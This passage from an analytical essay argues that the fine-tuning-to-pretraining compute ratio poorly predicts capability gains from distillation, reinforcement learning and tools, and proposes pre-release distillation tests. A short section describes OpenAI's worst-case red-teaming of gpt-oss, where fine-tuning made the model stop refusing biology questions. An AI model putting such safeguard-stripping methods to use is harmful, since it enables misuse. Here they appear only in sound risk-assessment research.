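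Gains also don't grow in proportion to the data. Hu and colleagues got a large gain from only 920 of R1's answers, so 150,000 exchanges could matter a great deal, and 151 million wouldn't necessarily matter a thousand times as much. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That supports the claim that the campaigns could have worked, but it also means the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what they achieved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the student's capability depends on the compute available to train it as well as on the number of outputs.

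Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the teacher's data. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

Training a model for one pass over 1.5 trillion tokens, after pretraining on 18 trillion, gives a compute ratio of about 8%. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured would therefore stay below Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold for the ratio test, even if the company behind it had trained on every token.

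### Is the teacher's contribution overstated?

In *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He accepts that some Chinese laboratories have abused access to closed models, and he wants American companies to be able to stop them. But he thinks the abuse consists of using false identities and extracting information the provider meant to hide. He considers training on another model's outputs standard practice, and his own Olmo models learned from both open and closed teachers. He worries that laws against distillation could make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use in the United States, which would hurt academics and small companies there. He estimates that replacing those models would take at least six months.

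Lambert's view of how much a teacher contributes is more moderate than his title suggests. Epoch AI reports that he thinks data on the scale of MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers the effect of distillation oversold. Beren argues that a stronger model's outputs are an excellent way to start a model reasoning, but are far from the main driver of progress at Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access to closed teachers would set these laboratories back temporarily, and the independent ones most. Anthropic holds the opposite view, that the laboratories' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

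Epoch AI's estimate falls between these positions. On individual tests, Epoch finds that distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 was worth several times the pretraining compute for science questions and orders of magnitude more for maths. Across a broad range of abilities, it guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, and doubts that this makes up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Part of the evidence comes from companies' own small models. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. The evidence is patchy, as Epoch acknowledges, but a several-fold saving from a few billion tokens of text is far more than a compute ratio below 0.1% would suggest.

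### The base stays the same and the teachers improve

The teachers available for a base model keep changing after its release, while the model itself stays the same. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some open-weight models that anyone could use as teachers. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests.

| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Capabilities index |
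|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | no estimate | 151.6 |

The best of these is slightly ahead of GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025. The scores are uncertain by several points either way, but the ranges for the first and last models don't overlap.

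The index rose by six points between the first model and Kimi K2.5, while training compute rose by less than 50%. So even a count that included the teacher's training compute would barely reflect the improvement in teachers. Other companies may have used some of the missing compute. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek distilled Claude, a student distilled from one of their recent models could also be learning indirectly from Claude.

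Closed models show roughly what future open teachers will be able to do. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months. Newer estimates are longer, but each covers a single field. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

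The four-month figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't train for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, whereas they say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

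Because open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a company's tests of a base model will soon be out of date if they use only the open teachers available on release day. Testing with the best closed teacher would roughly anticipate what the public could use within the year.

The lag between closed models and open ones could grow. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, Meta has moved away from open releases, and Epoch AI expects that leading companies may reserve their strongest models for selected customers. A longer lag would delay better teachers, but people could still use the ones they have already downloaded. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle to running a teacher. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

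## What the ratio test can still show

People use the compute ratio to answer three questions: how much someone has to spend to modify a base model, how capable that model can become, and whether the law should treat the result as a new model. A single percentage isn't enough to answer all three, because each depends on different facts.

### Cost, capability and legal status

The cost of modifying a base model is the student-side compute plus any charge for the teacher's outputs. It includes the teacher's own training only if the modifier has to pay for it.

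A fine-tuning budget shouldn't include the base model's pretraining, so it should be given in dollars or FLOP rather than as a ratio to pretraining compute. A small ratio can still mean a large amount of compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it with 1% of that would take more than twice the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

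OpenAI set an absolute budget when it assessed gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can't build such a model from scratch but has skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time. At $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, about five times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

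A compute count alone can't answer the second question, because it doesn't reflect what the training data contain. The pretraining compute in the denominator is somewhat more informative than the ratio. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes small puzzle-solving models of ten sizes, pretrained with 11 compute budgets and then fine-tuned on the same number of puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining always did better after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining budget was about 50,000 times the largest of these, so the pattern may not hold for large models. If it does, pretraining compute helps predict which of two similar base models will do better after the same distillation, but not how good either will become.

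The answer to the third question depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to have modifiers document their training data can use their own compute as the trigger, because they know how much they used. A law meant to stop a company from splitting one large training run into smaller ones has to add up all the company's runs, including those for its own teacher model. A law requiring safeguards against dangerous models should use the model's capabilities as the trigger.

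### Adding the teacher's compute

The obvious way to repair the ratio test is to add the teacher's compute to the numerator, which helps explain where a student's capability came from. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8B student of the updated R1 scored 86% on AIME 2024, slightly more than Qwen3-235B, and that Qwen3-235B took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute as the student.

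That figure must leave out almost all the compute used to produce the student. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, so pretraining it on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A sixty-thousandth of that is 8 × 10¹⁹, but pretraining the student's base took about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Adding roughly 4 × 10²⁴ for the teacher brings the student's total to 5.7 × 10²⁴, more than for the model it narrowly beat. The student takes little compute to run, and took little to make once its base and teacher existed, but its score also depended on the compute used to train them.

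The repaired ratio is a poor measure of the capability ceiling, because the ceiling is supposed to be a property of the base and the ratio also depends on other things. Suppose two teachers write the same solutions, word for word, but one took ten times as much compute to train. Students trained on either set would be identical, but one would have a much higher ratio. The result can also depend on who trained the teacher and how many students share it, as the shared count for R1's students showed.

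It is also unclear how much of the compute behind a teacher to count. Epoch AI found that at three AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up less than half of the compute each used for research and development. The rest went to work such as experiments, and a teacher benefits from what its developer learned in them. If the same was true of DeepSeek and the count included this research, R1's share would more than double, and the full count for the 32B student would rise from 105% to over 200%.

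A teacher that took more compute to train is also not necessarily better. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but did significantly worse on benchmarks because DeepSeek used newer and more efficient methods. A student of the Llama model would therefore have a higher ratio than the same student trained from DeepSeek-V3, despite having a weaker teacher. The experiments on the capacity gap also found that a stronger teacher can be worse for a small student.

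The repaired ratio can also be low when the gain is large. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on data from R1 and then applying reinforcement learning. Epoch AI describes the model's benchmark scores as comparable to R1's. R1's entire training comes to only about 9% of the base model's compute, and the reinforcement learning adds less than 1%. Epoch gives no figure for the fine-tuning on R1's data, but unless it used an unusually large amount of compute, the total is below Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold. The repaired test would then predict a small gain, even though the model had roughly caught up with R1.

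### When no stronger teacher exists

A defender of the ratio test could limit the claim to cases where no stronger teacher exists. The test would still be useful for the most advanced base models, since few models are stronger.

R1-Zero is a good test of this version because its reinforcement learning used no worked solutions. That training raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9% in 101,000 H800 GPU hours, or 3.8% of the 2.664 million hours that DeepSeek reports for pretraining V3-Base.

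Epoch AI based its much higher estimate, a fifth of pretraining compute, on the first version of DeepSeek's paper, which didn't give the number of answers per training step. Epoch used the settings from an older DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in the calculation. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 1/128 as many answers per step.

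The chip-hours probably also overstate the compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining.

| Basis of the estimate | Reinforcement learning (10²² FLOP) | Share of V3-Base's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's early assumptions | 61 | 19% |
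| Reported chip-hours, at the speed of pretraining | 12 | 3.8% |
| Reported chip-hours, at 5–20% of peak speed | 1.8–7.2 | 0.5–2.2% |
| 5.3 million answers of 6,000 tokens each | 1.2 | 0.4% |

Every estimate that uses the revised figures is far below 15%, yet R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on AIME. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the gain, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which took place after DeepSeek had finished collecting V3-Base's data. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, scored 43.2% on the same test. On the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero improved most on the hardest problems, from about 55% to 90%.

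So the narrower claim fails too, at least for competition maths. R1-Zero is an imperfect case, because V3-Base's web training data included some answers from OpenAI's models. Part of the gain also came from using more compute on each answer, because the model learned to write much longer ones. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That estimate assumes that the model was an earlier Claude with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The distinction hardly matters for judging what a released base model could do, though, because anyone who runs the model can let it think for longer.

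The gain was also narrow. R1-Zero scored only 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions, against 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3. This may be because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to check answers, which DeepSeek acknowledges is difficult to build for tasks like writing. DeepSeek also lists hard questions and enough compute as requirements, and the base model has to succeed occasionally.

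One might therefore limit the claim further, to cases with neither a stronger teacher nor an automatic check. But the survey by Davidson and colleagues includes two counterexamples that rely on tools:

- WebGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a web browser, took about 0.01% of the original training compute. On a test of factual questions, the improvement was worth more than 13 times the training compute.
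- Toolformer, which learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 0.1%. Its improvement was worth more than 20 times the training compute on tests of facts, maths and dates.

In both cases much of the new capability came from outside the model, as it does with a teacher. The ratio test therefore has to assume that the fine-tuning draws on no outside source of capability, including answer keys and tools as well as stronger teachers. The clearest case that meets this condition is extra training on text like the pretraining data. The scaling laws predict a small gain there, but few people fine-tune a model for that purpose.

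### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues measures the benefit of fine-tuning directly. In 2025 Epoch AI applied the idea to reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores across a family of models, then used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model.

By this method, OpenAI's o1 gained the equivalent of about nine times GPT-4o's training compute on GPQA Diamond. The estimates across several models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with 10 as the central value. Epoch thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

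The method needs several comparable models to fit the curve, and Epoch didn't have enough for the Qwen or DeepSeek families. Another problem with DeepSeek was that V3 was partly distilled from an early version of R1. Epoch's later estimates for the R1 students also differed greatly between science and maths, so no single number describes distillation's effect on them.

Small errors matter more as scores approach 100%. Suppose scores follow a simple S-curve from 0 to 100%, and a ninefold increase in compute raises them from 48% to 77%, as in the o1 comparison. Going from 50% to 52% then takes about 15% more compute, while going from 95% to 97% takes about 2.5 times as much. On an easy test, a two-point difference that could be noise would look like a large gain.

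The result can also depend on model size. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Both concern pretraining, but the gain from distillation may also depend on scale. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how the gains they surveyed change with training compute. Someone who measures the benefit of a teacher on an 8B student can't safely assume the same multiple for a 400B one.

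The main drawback for a release decision is that somebody has to fine-tune the model first. Compute-equivalent gain can then summarise how much a particular teacher improved a particular base model, but it can't predict how much the next teacher will.

### Distilling a model before its release

Modifying a base and testing the result is a more direct way to learn what outsiders could do with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open release should test a reasonable range of feasible modifications, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b before its release, training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

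The fine-tuning of gpt-oss relied mainly on reinforcement learning. In biology, a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, helped by writing problems rather than demonstrating solutions. It added errors to laboratory protocols from the internet, and gpt-oss learned to find them.

The study did include one small distillation experiment, in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues had an internal precursor of o3 attempt capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They kept the successful attempts and fine-tuned gpt-oss on them. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded the teacher's messages to bring them closer to its own style. Neither version improved gpt-oss's performance.

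This is useful evidence that a student doesn't always benefit from a stronger model's successes. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges with 367 attempts at each, so it apparently had some latent ability to bring out. Distillation on this scale didn't make those rare successes more common.

There are several reasons not to read more into the result:

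- OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively by reinforcement learning, so it had less to gain than a base model. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon.
- The challenges used for training numbered only 264, and the distillation experiment used just some of them.
- The teacher may not have been strong enough. In simulations of attacks on whole networks, even o3 solved nothing without hints, so it had no successful attempts for a student to copy.

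The team also did not try distilling a teacher's solutions in biology, where fine-tuning had helped more. Most of that improvement came from getting the model to stop refusing and to use a web browser.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned versions scored below o3 on nearly every test. These results informed OpenAI's decision to release the model, but they reflect what OpenAI's methods and teacher models could achieve in 2025.

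A fuller test would give distillation the same effort as reinforcement learning. The developer would generate a large set of solutions with the strongest teacher it could obtain, open or closed, and train the model on them before applying reinforcement learning. This combination has worked better than either method alone. The developer should try more than one teacher and both long and short solutions, because the strongest teacher isn't always the best for a given student. If it also plans to publish the base model, it should test the base model separately.

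Such a test wouldn't cost much compared with pretraining a large model, but access to a teacher model could be a problem. OpenAI could use its own unreleased models and versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. A smaller developer would need another company's permission to train on its model's outputs, and a commercial teacher would probably refuse to answer many of the relevant questions. The developer would also have to keep the resulting data and models secure; Wallace and colleagues did not release theirs.

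### Testing again as teachers improve

A test before release covers only the teachers that exist at the time, and better ones soon follow. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer for future improvements, which means taking protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. It is hard to know how large the buffer should be.

Repeated tests could help set it. A developer could keep the base, the questions and the training method fixed, and distil from each new leading teacher in turn. Suppose the base scores 20% on a test of a dangerous skill before distillation, and 35%, 41% and 46% after distillation from three successive teachers. If the danger level were 50%, the next teacher might well bring the model to that level. A developer that tested only with the first teacher would have seen a margin of 15 points.

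These numbers are invented. A real trend could level off if the student became too small to learn more from its teachers. It could also jump if someone found a better training method, so a good test should also update the method from time to time.

Although released weights can't be recalled, testing them can warn the people who have to defend against misuse, and it shows how large a safety margin to leave when the developer releases its next model. But someone has to keep paying for the tests when the model may no longer earn its developer anything, and a law requiring them would have to specify how long they must continue.

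### The case for keeping the ratio

Despite its faults, the compute ratio is easy to work out, often from just two token counts. Epoch AI defends training compute as a measure because developers roughly decide the amount before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and it allows comparisons between organisations. Compute-equivalent gain and distillation tests both require a finished model and a good deal of work.

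Epoch's defence is mainly about total training compute, though, and only part of it applies to the ratio. The most capable models will probably still come from the largest training budgets, so a threshold on total compute helps find them. A high ratio means only that someone has trained a model a great deal more, and the model may still be small and weak. It is still a good reason to look at what the training was for, and if nothing has changed, the only harm is one unnecessary check.

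A low ratio is much weaker evidence, even though a rule that treats it as a sign of a small gain would usually be right. Most public fine-tuned models are probably modest adaptations. If 80,000 of them had low ratios and 80 of those were strong distillations like DeepSeek's, the rule would miss all 80 and still be right 99.9% of the time, only because such models are rare.

Developers and regulators could keep the advantages of the ratio by also asking which models, tools or automatic checks contributed to the fine-tuning. A developer usually knows this before training starts, and an auditor can check the answer against the training records. A low ratio is reasonable grounds for expecting a small gain if there was no such source, but if a strong teacher model wrote the data, the fine-tuned model needs testing however low the ratio is.
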